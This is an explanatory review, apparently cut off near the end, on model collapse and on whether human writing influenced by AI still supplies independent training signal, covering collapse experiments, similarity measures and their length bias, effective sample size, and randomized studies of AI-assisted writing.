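# Human Writing That Converges on AI Writing, and Whether Human Data Still Carries Independent Signal

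## Model collapse and what it assumes about human data

Model collapse is a process in which successive generative models, trained on the outputs of earlier ones, match the original data less and less closely. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce new text, images or other data resembling their training data. The first things to disappear are the words, styles, ideas and views that are rare in human data, which statisticians call the tails of the distribution. This matters in practice because developers take much of their training text from the web, which now contains text written by earlier models.

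Most studies of model collapse recommend some version of keeping human data in the training mix. In many of them, the developer adds newly collected human data at each round of training. This remedy works in experiments, where the models cannot affect the source of the human data. Outside the laboratory, the people who supply the data also use the models. They ask chatbots for ideas, read AI-written text and edit with AI help, so some of what they write afterwards may resemble the models' output. Whether the remedy still works in that case depends on the assumptions collapse research made about human data.

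### Learning from a sample

Training a language model means estimating probabilities from examples. Each text that people might write has some probability of appearing, and developers have only a finite collection of texts drawn from that distribution. Training adjusts the model until the text it generates has roughly the same statistics as the collection, so common phrases appear often, uncommon ones appear rarely, and whatever is missing from the collection is missing from the model too.

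*RAG Collapse* (2026), a paper on AI systems that retrieve their own earlier writing, uses a die to illustrate the problem. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that you never get a 2. If that happens and you reweight the die to match your rolls, the probability of a 2 becomes zero, and further rolling can't bring it back.

Suppose people use a phrase in 0.1% of texts, and a developer collects 1,000 texts at random. On average, such a sample contains one text with the phrase. But each text lacks it with probability 0.999, so all of them lack it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives the general formula, (1 − π)^n, for the probability that an item with frequency π is absent from n draws. A phrase that people use in 1% of texts would be missing from a sample of 1,000 only about once in 23,000 tries. This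 difference is the main reason rare cases vanish first.

A model trained only on a sample without the phrase cannot restore it. The phrase might still come out by accident, because a neural network gives a tiny probability to almost any string of words, but the training data hold no information about how often people use it. If the next model trains on 1,000 texts from this one, it will lack that information too. If the phrase does survive one round, it can be lost in the same way in the next. If each model reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly, the chance that the phrase has gone is about 53% after two rounds and 63% after three.

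Real training sets run to trillions of words, so a phrase that occurs in one text out of a thousand won't go missing by chance, but rarer things still can. Anything that a dataset should contain once on average has about a 37% chance of being missing, whether the dataset holds a thousand texts or a billion. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that when each model trains on samples from the one before, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

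### The collapse experiment and the reply to it

The best-known demonstration of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* after a 2023 preprint. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the data distribution, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. The main cause it identifies is finite sampling, as in the phrase example. A model too simple to represent the data, or a training procedure that misses the best available fit, can add to the effect.

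Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the collection. Then they cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and combined the results into an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate a dataset for the model after it, continuing for nine generations.

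The researchers scored every generation on human-written test text by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the text. The model trained on the real collection scored 34. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later generations worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data back in at each generation, the loss was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

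The researchers generated text by beam search, which could have exaggerated the effect because it looks for highly probable continuations and therefore drops rare ones by itself. Le repeated the experiment without beam search, drawing words at random according to the model's probabilities, and also removed the human-written prompts. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations when no human data was added. Le also ran a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The table gives the share of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) that the training data still contained at the end, relative to the start.

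| Fresh human data in each round | Simple word model, Darwin, 12 rounds | OPT-125m, Wikipedia text, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

OPT-125m degrades less without fresh data, probably because each generation in this design restarts from the same pretrained weights, which were already trained on a lot of human text. The Darwin column shows more clearly how fresh data helps. A 10% share of fresh sentences contains only 15% of the rare words on its own, but the loop retains 49% because each round adds a different handful of rare words and copying preserves some of the earlier ones.

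Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments replace earlier data with each generation's output, whereas new text on the web accumulates alongside the old. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and after each round sampled a new dataset of the same size from the latest model. Prediction error on the original kind of story rose round after round when the new dataset replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when they added the new dataset to all the earlier data.

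To test whether accumulation helped only by making the training set larger, the researchers grew a purely synthetic dataset to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the protection came from keeping the original data. In a mathematical analysis of linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement, but under accumulation it never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-round value.

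This is strong evidence for keeping an archive, but weaker evidence about what happens to rare cases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the accumulation test on an image model trained on photographs of celebrities, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. The language experiment has an odder limitation, which is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" data, TinyStories. None of the experiments added new human data along the way, and the researchers left that case to future work.

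In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of repeatedly training image models on generated images. With synthetic data alone, the quality or diversity of the images fell from round to round. Adding the same real images in each round delayed the decline, and adding enough fresh real images prevented it. They also found that developers can maintain quality by having the model generate only its more typical outputs, but diversity then falls even faster. Commercial systems commonly sacrifice diversity for quality in this way, so sampling error is not the only reason rarer kinds of output disappear.

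Some researchers find that fresh data is not enough. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf ran a language-model loop for up to 50 generations and measured how much the generated texts differed from one another. With no fresh data, or only 1%, this diversity dropped by about 36%. More fresh data slowed the drop but didn't stop it. They expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every version of the loop, though this extrapolates beyond the generations they ran. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a review of the field, also calls the relief from real data temporary, partly because good human data is scarce and the balance between human and generated data is hard to maintain.

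### Disagreement over the word

Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of collapse. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: variety shrinking to nothing, whole clusters of the data vanishing or blurring together, the tails disappearing, or the model producing things with no counterpart in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves as its training data grows.

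Whether a result counts as model collapse depends on the definition. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a face-generating model doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar inconsistency in the preprint by Shumailov's team. It defines early collapse as the loss of tails, but one of its central proofs concerns a growing distance from the original data, which grows because the average drifts away, whatever happens to the tails.

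Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the scenario in which synthetic text on the web makes future models useless rests on unrealistic set-ups. Taking the simplest mathematical model of the process at face value, they calculate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. They are not neutral, since Rylan Schaeffer was also a lead author of the reply to Shumailov's team. It is therefore more telling that they still expect present practice to lose real tail data, and say only that the amount and speed are unclear.

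Work from 2026 has not changed this picture much. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers retain and how the size of the training set changes. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that making just 0.1% of the training set synthetic can stop a model from improving as data grows, and a finding that keeping the original human text limits the drift. Both results can be true, because the first compares the model with one trained only on human data, while the second is about whether models keep getting worse.

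In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) advise developers to keep a steady core of human data in every round, cap the synthetic share and record where each synthetic item came from. They suggest caps such as 60% to 90% synthetic data for low-risk creative work and 10% or less for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They offer no experiments to support these numbers, which are best read as rules of thumb. They also note that the human core is expensive and does not scale well.

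### Four assumptions about fresh human data

Cost affects how much human data developers can get. Analyses of model collapse also assume that the data itself has certain properties, and researchers mostly leave these assumptions unstated.

Studies of model collapse usually assume that human data comes from the same distribution in every round. Alemohammad and colleagues define the fresh samples in each generation as draws from a fixed reference distribution. Shumailov and colleagues let each new training set include data from the original distribution, and stress that collapse occurs even when that distribution does not shift. Xie and Hu's formal description also keeps the human part of the mixture identical at every round. This assumption is a sensible way to isolate the effect of training on model output, but it leaves open what happens when the human source changes.

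Collapse theory also assumes that human data does not depend on the models. In the set-up of Alemohammad and colleagues, every item is either a real sample from the reference distribution or a synthetic sample from a model, and model output never alters the reference distribution. As Le puts it, collapse theory treats outside information as an "exogenous archive" that developers can draw on in whatever quantity they need. The assumption is easy to miss because human data is defined by who wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues call for further data "not generated by LLMs" (large language models), but a text can meet that condition even if its author took the argument, the outline and half the vocabulary from a chatbot.

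Human writing can change a good deal over time and still be independent of AI models. Slang, news and fashion alter it every year without any influence from AI, and a model that trains on writing that has changed in this way will learn something that earlier models could not have supplied.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers need access to real human-produced data wherever the tails of the distribution matter, and they add that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalized groups. Any single batch of human data will miss some rare cases, but this does little harm as long as people keep producing them, since the next batch may include them. For example, a sample of 1,000 texts will miss a phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 texts about 37% of the time. If people came to use the phrase a tenth as often, the sample would miss it about 90% of the time, even if humans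 wrote every text.

The last assumption is that the authors are independent draws. Shumailov and colleagues treat each dataset as a set of independent and identically distributed items, and the linear analysis by Gerstgrasser and colleagues also assumes independent data points. The 37% figure depends on this too. Suppose the 1,000 texts came from 200 groups of five authors, and the five in each group either all used the phrase or all didn't, because they took their wording from a common source. The phrase would still occur in 0.1% of texts on average, but the sample would amount to only 200 independent draws, so the chance of missing the phrase would be about 82%. Experiments on collapse rarely address this assumption. In Le's simplest runs, for instance, all the fresh sentences come from a single book, so the question of independence between authors does not arise.

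### The direct and the indirect route

A training set can lose human signal in two ways. The direct and familiar way is for machine-written text to enter data that its collectors take to be human. Alemohammad and colleagues point to LAION-5B, a large public image dataset that contains pictures from several earlier generators, and to the reviews, websites and data labels that AI now produces, often with no indication of their origin. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists the usual defences as data cleaning, watermarking (hidden marks that identify model output), policies on synthetic data and, "in some cases, blissful ignorance". Its theoretical analysis supports several of these measures in some settings but finds that they fail in other settings.

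In the indirect route, the loss occurs because people's own writing has moved toward AI outputs. One person might ask a chatbot for essay ideas, then write the essay without further help. Another might never use a chatbot but read AI text all day and pick up its phrasing. Both essays and other texts written this way are human-authored, meaning that a person composed the wording, even if that person had read AI text or taken ideas from an AI.

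Suppose the current model has lost the phrase from the earlier example, and half of the 1,000 texts in a supposedly human sample come from that model. Only 500 texts could contain the phrase, so the chance of missing it rises from 37% to 61%. The chance is also 61% if people wrote all 1,000 texts, but the writers of half of them followed the model so closely that they no longer use the phrase. As far as this phrase goes, the two samples are equally bad for training the next model. With the first sample, a perfect detector of machine text would find the 500 machine-written texts, and the developer could replace them. With the second, it would find nothing to replace, because people wrote all the texts.

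The detector cannot measure independent signal, which is the part of human data that would have been the same if the models' outputs had been different. A training set's independent share is the fraction of it that carries this signal. In both versions of the example, the independent share with respect to the phrase is one half, although humans wrote 50% of the text in one version and 100% in the other. People who follow a model that closely are an extreme case. Experiments on writing with AI can partly show how far real writers move toward AI writing.

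The direct route doesn't change how people write. All four assumptions may still hold for their writing, but it is hard to find among the machine text. The indirect route, by definition, makes human writing depend on the models. It also undermines the assumption of separate draws, because many people consult a small number of models, and two strangers who ask the same chatbot the same question may get the same outline. People have always shared sources such as textbooks and newspapers, but a chatbot is unusual because its developer will later train its successor on writing by people who consulted it.

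The assumption of a stable distribution also fails if writers keep adjusting to current models, because each new model then changes the human data its successor receives. The effect on rare cases is less clear. Human writing can move closer to typical model output without writers becoming more alike, and a chatbot can even teach someone a word they would never have met otherwise. Human data would lose rare cases if people stopped writing what models seldom produce. That is plausible, since models themselves lose rare cases, but it does not follow simply from models influencing how people write.

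Some recent work has begun to drop the assumption that AI does not affect the human source of data. Le argues that this assumption fails for the systems that motivate the research, because people increasingly consult the models instead of finding things out for themselves. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) examines whether contact with AI-generated data could cause a "cultural collapse" in human populations by reducing the variation that cumulative culture depends on. The paper assumes this reduction and works out its consequences, so it is not evidence that the reduction occurs.

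Old archives solve part of the problem. Text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 cannot have been influenced by it, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have already collected such data. In Le's fixed-world experiments, keeping every past corpus preserved all of the rare words. But when Le trained models on a world of 2,000 fictional facts that changed at a set rate, the share of outdated answers rose with that rate. An archive that ends in 2022 keeps the rare words of that time but lacks the words, facts and opinions that people have come up with since. To get those, developers need newer text from people who may have been talking to the models.

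## How to tell whether human data has lost diversity or independence

Fresh human data only helps against model collapse if it still contains things the models would not have produced. Studies of this question mostly measure how similar texts are, and they often conflate three claims. The first is homogenization, meaning people's writing has become more similar to other people's. The second is convergence toward AI, meaning people's writing has become more similar to AI writing. The third is dependence on AI, meaning people would have written something else if the models' outputs had been different.

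Homogenization can happen without AI. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, followed comments on two political Reddit forums through 30 major events in American politics. Comments in separate threads became much more alike in the week of an event and the week after, because people were writing about the same news. The effect was gone by the sixth week.

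Human writing can also become more like AI writing without depending on it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The words in these papers had started getting longer before their authors could have used chatbots. Chatbots often write dense, formal prose too, so the early part of this change probably brought the papers closer to AI writing by coincidence. The papers' vocabulary also grew more varied, so they didn't become more uniform.

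Writing can depend on AI without resembling it, and that dependence is harder to spot. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. A writer who drops the word so that nobody takes her for a chatbot makes her writing less like AI's, but it still depends on AI, because she would have kept "delve" if ChatGPT had overused some other word. The abstracts don't prove that people did this in their own prose. Geng and Trotta suggest that authors were selecting or editing ChatGPT's outputs.

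A similarity score can't establish dependence. The direct way to test for it is to change what the model produces and see whether people's work changes too. Kosch and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which Jakesch and colleagues gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that favored one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they later reported.

### Spelling, style guides and true facts

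An AI spelling checker that changes "recieve" to "receive" makes texts more alike and brings them closer to AI output. The correction also depends on the AI in the strict sense that a checker with different output would have left a different word, but any competent checker, or a dictionary from 1950, would have led to the same correction. The next model's training data loses only some evidence about how people misspell words.

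Detectors that look for AI wording can overstate how much AI contributed to a text. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on human essays that a language model had lightly corrected. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged 54.6% of them as AI. Their own detector, which examines a text's ideas instead of its wording, flagged 0.5%.

A newspaper's style guide makes its reporters write more alike. If an editor wrote the guide in 2010, the reporters' articles are independent of chatbots but not of one another, so 50 reporters tell you less about how people punctuate than 50 strangers would. If the editor had a chatbot write the guide, every article depends on the chatbot, including those by reporters who have never used one. The similarity score could be the same in both cases.

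Suppose that 1,000 people who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia ask a chatbot, learn that it is Canberra, and write that down. Their answers are now more like one another, more like the chatbot's, and dependent on it, so all three claims are true. The data has improved because the answers are now right, but it is less useful as evidence. If these people had each looked in an atlas, their answers would have been a check on the chatbot. Because they relied on the chatbot instead, they might have written "Melbourne" if it had given that answer. This loss matters a good deal to a developer who wants to find the model's mistakes, but not to one who only wants correct answers.

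### Grades of AI involvement

How much a text can depend on AI, and in what way, varies with what the writer used it for.

| Grade | Example | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | The writer neither uses chatbots nor reads AI text | Person |
| Exposure only | The writer has read AI text but writes without AI help | Person |
| AI ideas, human wording | The writer composes an essay from a chatbot's outline | Person |
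| AI editing | The writer drafts an essay and a chatbot revises it | Both |
| AI drafting | A chatbot writes the essay from the writer's instructions | Mostly or wholly machine |

Text is human-authored only when a person chooses the words, whether that person has had no contact with AI, has been exposed to AI writing, or is expressing ideas that came from AI. Studies of AI editing and drafting can't show how people write when they choose the words themselves, so they bear mainly on the direct route.

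*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) is evidence that AI editing changes style differently from AI drafting, rather than just less. It compares 14 features of style across 45,000 human and AI texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Editing mainly changed lexical density (roughly, the share of words that carry content), which helps relatively little in telling AI drafts from human writing. Edits also differ from one another in ways a single score can miss. *MixDetect* (2026) scores the amount of AI editing by multiplying the share of words affected by the average strength of the change. Heavy changes (0.8) to 10% of the words therefore get the same score as light changes (0.2) to 40%, though a reader might find the two texts very different.

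The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that this American writers' organisation at first let authors use AI for brainstorming and outlining in books it certifies as human-authored. After authors objected, the Guild removed the wording that allowed this, because a detailed AI outline can replace human creativity. But its definition still concerns only who produced the text, so a book that a person wrote from a chatbot's outline might qualify.

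Rajendhran and colleagues tested how much a check on wording misses in such cases. They had a language model write 50 stories and reduced each story to an outline. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members then wrote new stories from the outlines, in person and without seeing the originals. The idea detector has a language model reduce a text to a list of its points before judging it, which removes most of the original wording. It flagged 68% of the new stories as AI, while Pangram flagged 8%.

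These stories are an extreme case because the writers followed complete outlines, and most people who ask a chatbot for ideas probably take less from it. The detector also measures resemblance, so it might well flag a story with a typical AI plot even if the writer came up with it without AI.

### Four ways to measure similarity

Many studies of homogenization rely on embeddings. A program called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers calculate the cosine for every pair of texts and take the average. If x₁ to xₙ are the vectors, each scaled to length 1, the average is

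H = (sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, three texts with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so H, their mean, is 0.47. If the third text's vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, H would be 0.79. To measure convergence toward AI, researchers can compare each human text with AI texts instead of with other human texts.

Another family of measures counts repeated sequences of words. Take the sentences "people use AI tools" and "people use AI daily". Each contains three two-word sequences, but only four of the six are distinct, so the diversity score is 4/6, or 0.67. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares many variants. Self-BLEU scores how many short sequences each text shares with the others, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and self-repetition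 counts four-word sequences that recur in other texts. You can also measure repetition by compressing all the texts with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive text shrinks more. This quick method captured much the same information as most of the slower ones.

Researchers also measure features of style. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists common ones such as average sentence length, the spread of sentence lengths within a text, and the rate of hedging words such as "perhaps" per 1,000 words. Homogenization reduces how much a feature varies between authors. If one author averages 12 words per sentence and another averages 28, the variance between them is large, and if both move to 20, it falls to zero, even though each might still mix long and short sentences as much as before. If all authors instead lengthened their sentences by five words, they could move closer to AI without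 becoming more alike.

The last approach is to count distinct ideas. Human coders or a language model list the ideas in each text, merge those that mean the same thing, and count how many remain. The result depends on how readily the coders merge ideas and on how many people took part, since a larger group will usually come up with more ideas. A fair comparison therefore needs groups of equal size and coders who don't know which group used AI.

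Counting is laborious, but it detects the loss of rare cases much better than averaging over pairs does. Suppose 990 of 1,000 writers choose the same plot and the other ten each invent their own. If those ten switch to the common plot, the number of distinct plots falls from 11 to 1. An average over all pairs would hardly change, because 98% of pairs already shared a plot.

The measures can disagree because they capture different kinds of diversity. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that the wording of competition code had converged while the approaches behind it stayed varied. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to diversity, most often text length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words score as less diverse than human-written summaries averaging 52, because longer texts have more room for repetition.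 Kosch and colleagues therefore used vocabulary measures designed to stay stable across lengths.

### The text-length problem in embeddings

Liu and Shu's paper began as a re-examination of Liu's earlier study. That study covered r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, Reddit forums where people ask questions of conservatives and liberals, from 2019 to 2025. Similarity among right-leaning users of the conservative forum had been falling, but after December 2022, the month following ChatGPT's release, it rose 0.0081 above its earlier trend. Left-leaning users of the liberal forum changed far less, so AI seemed to have homogenized only the conservatives.

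The encoder in that study was DeBERTa, which its developers had not trained to measure text similarity. Encoders like this tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.92, regardless of topic, and longer comments lay closer to the common direction than short ones. To measure the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT, even though the comments and their writers were the same.

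On the conservative forum, the average comment by a right-leaning user shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022. As the comments got shorter, the cosine similarity between them fell, which looked like growing diversity. When comment length leveled off after 2022, the similarity stopped falling too. Compared with the earlier downward trend, this looked like sudden homogenization.

Liu and Shu checked this explanation with a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month. The placebo data reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. A simulation that kept the content fixed and varied only the length reproduced 78%.

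To correct for length, they compare comments only with others of similar length. They sort all comments into five bands, divided at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, calculate the average cosine within each band, and then average the five results with equal weight. This reduced the difference between the camps from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series to 1.09, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). They also recommend using encoders trained to compare sentences, although some of these are also sensitive to length. Cutting the comments to different lengths barely changed the results from one such encoder, mpnet, but changed those from another, BGE, even more than those from DeBERTa.

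The correction removes the contrast between conservatives and liberals, but it doesn't prove that AI had no effect on either. In the corrected data, all the groups drifted toward greater similarity after 2022, relative to their 2021–22 trend. Liu and Shu don't count this as a break, and their statistical test is too likely to find effects. They also chose the corrected measure after discovering the problem. The corrected data shows more clearly that conservatives and liberals moved closer to each other between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have contributed.

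The same problem appeared in 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT's release, DeBERTa similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations on two of the technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux. It rose more in the placebo data, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Here the answers had become longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux.

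Liu and Shu then rated ten of 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings at medium or higher risk of this error. Studies that compare one period with another are the most exposed, because the length of online writing changes for many reasons. Six of these 12 studies were at risk, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Among studies that compared groups at one time, the risk came from unsuitable encoders, and none of the 14 that used sentence-trained encoders or commercial embedding services was at risk. The ratings measure exposure to the error, so a study at risk may still be right.

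The critique casts much less doubt on randomized experiments. Doshi and Hauser's experiment on stories written with AI ideas still shows a rise in similarity under all three encoders. But subtracting the average vector and rescaling the remainder to full length, a popular remedy for crowded vectors, turned that rise into an apparent fall. The vectors for AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtraction left little of them, and rescaling magnified the small differences that remained. Researchers who correct for length or crowding should therefore also report the uncorrected result.

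### The effective number of independent authors

Similarity between authors also limits what a large dataset can reveal. Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average, such as how highly people rate a certain kind of answer, from n authors whose ratings each have variance σ². If the authors are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n, so it shrinks steadily as the dataset grows. If the average correlation between two authors is r, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), a standard formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to human ratings of AI answers. The additional term is there because each author partly repeats each of the n − 1 others. The number of independent authors who would give the same precision is therefore

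n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 10,000 authors and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is about 99. With a million authors and the same correlation, it is just under 100, because it cannot exceed 1/r. The formula also fits the earlier example of 1,000 texts from 200 groups of five, in which the members of a group always make the same choice. Each author has a correlation of 1 with four others and 0 with the other 995, so r averages 4/999 and the effective number is exactly 200.

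Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for that smaller number to nine AI models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with similarly correlated errors could never raise this above 2.6. Asking a single model the same question repeatedly helps even less. In tests reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings.

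Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task. The estimate is rough because he drew the human votes from pooled answers instead of following individual people. The answers also date from 2020, so these people could not have asked ChatGPT. If people now consult the same few models before they answer, their errors may become more correlated, and a panel of ten would then be equivalent to fewer independent judges, closer to the figure for a panel of models.

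The formula gives the precision of an average, and r can differ for every quantity. Ten thousand authors whose opinions correlate at 0.01 may still use far more rare words between them than 99 authors would. The effective number therefore doesn't measure the independent share of a dataset or how many different things it contains.

Adding more authors also does not remove a bias that they all share. Suppose 40% of people would support a policy on their own, but a chatbot makes everyone a little more favourable and support rises to 45%. A survey of 10,000 people will give a figure of about 45%, and a survey of ten million will give one even closer to that. The correlation between people's answers may not reveal the bias either. If the chatbot raises everyone's chance of saying yes by the same amount, their answers can still vary independently around the new average, in which case r is zero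 and the effective number is the full 10,000. To detect the shift, researchers need a comparison group that had no contact with the chatbot, or one that used a chatbot with a different bias.

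## Experiments on writing and inventing with AI help

Randomized experiments provide the comparison group that similarity scores lack. Researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or alone, so the unassisted group shows roughly what the assisted group would have written without AI. In most of these experiments, AI-assisted work is more alike than unassisted work. The finding dates from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since mostly studied when it holds and which parts of a text it affects.

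AI help can make people's work converge in several ways. Many people consult the same model, which gives them similar answers. They build on the first idea it offers (the indirect route), and they accept the words it suggests and let it edit their writing (the direct route).

### Many writers and one source

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether the variety of the source matters by giving the same writers two different models. They hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words, one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text, while OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on human feedback, as developers do with chatbots. The experiment produced 300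 essays, ten in each setting on each of ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school.

Whenever a writer pressed the tab key, the program offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. They accepted one about 70% of the time with either model. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in its essays, and InstructGPT supplied 32%.

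The researchers then had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, and they used ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, to compare essays on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The difference between GPT-3 and no AI could easily be chance, but the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than either other set. The InstructGPT essays also contained fewer distinct points. Under one rule for merging similar points, 88% of their points were unique, compared with 94% in the essays written alone.

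The writers used the two models about equally, so the likely explanation is that InstructGPT offered them less variety. Its five suggestions for the same request overlapped almost twice as much as GPT-3's. The text-length problem is an unlikely explanation because the essays written with the two models were of similar length (368 and 381 words on average).

Because the program recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the human text from the machine text. The repetition was concentrated in the passages InstructGPT supplied. The writers' own phrases were no more repetitive than in essays written alone, and the points they contributed were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The loss of diversity in this experiment therefore came mainly from the model's text, not from changes in what people wrote themselves. With keystroke records like these, which nobody has for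 text on the web, a developer could delete the machine-written third of each essay and keep human text about as varied as it would have been without InstructGPT.

However, Jakesch and colleagues found that an AI assistant can also shift what people think, so the writers' own sentences may not have been independent even if variety was unchanged.

People also get similar suggestions when they ask a model for ideas instead of words. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which people used ChatGPT to help them come up with ideas. Each person produced more ideas, but different people's ideas became more alike because ChatGPT had suggested similar ones to all of them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for reduced diversity across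 groups, including a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues (2025). The ChatGPT experiment and the brainstorming study both concern AI ideas, so their results don't depend on AI wording in finished prose.

Inoshita and colleagues' review includes another comparison that comes closer to counting rare cases. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025) analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

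Switching to another company's model may not make ideas much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make models more creative, found that ideas from several models leaned heavily toward digital and technological solutions. Some prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the models' ideas as a whole remained similar.

### Starting from the model's idea

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, studied what happens when people take an idea from a model and write the text themselves. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom, not selected for writing skill, to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five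 ideas. Nearly nine in ten of those with access to GPT-4 asked for an idea. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, so the wording was human, although a writer could have retyped a phrase.

To measure similarity, they calculated the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on a scale of 0 to 100, but the scores of people working alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Liu and Shu's re-analysis also found a rise in similarity.

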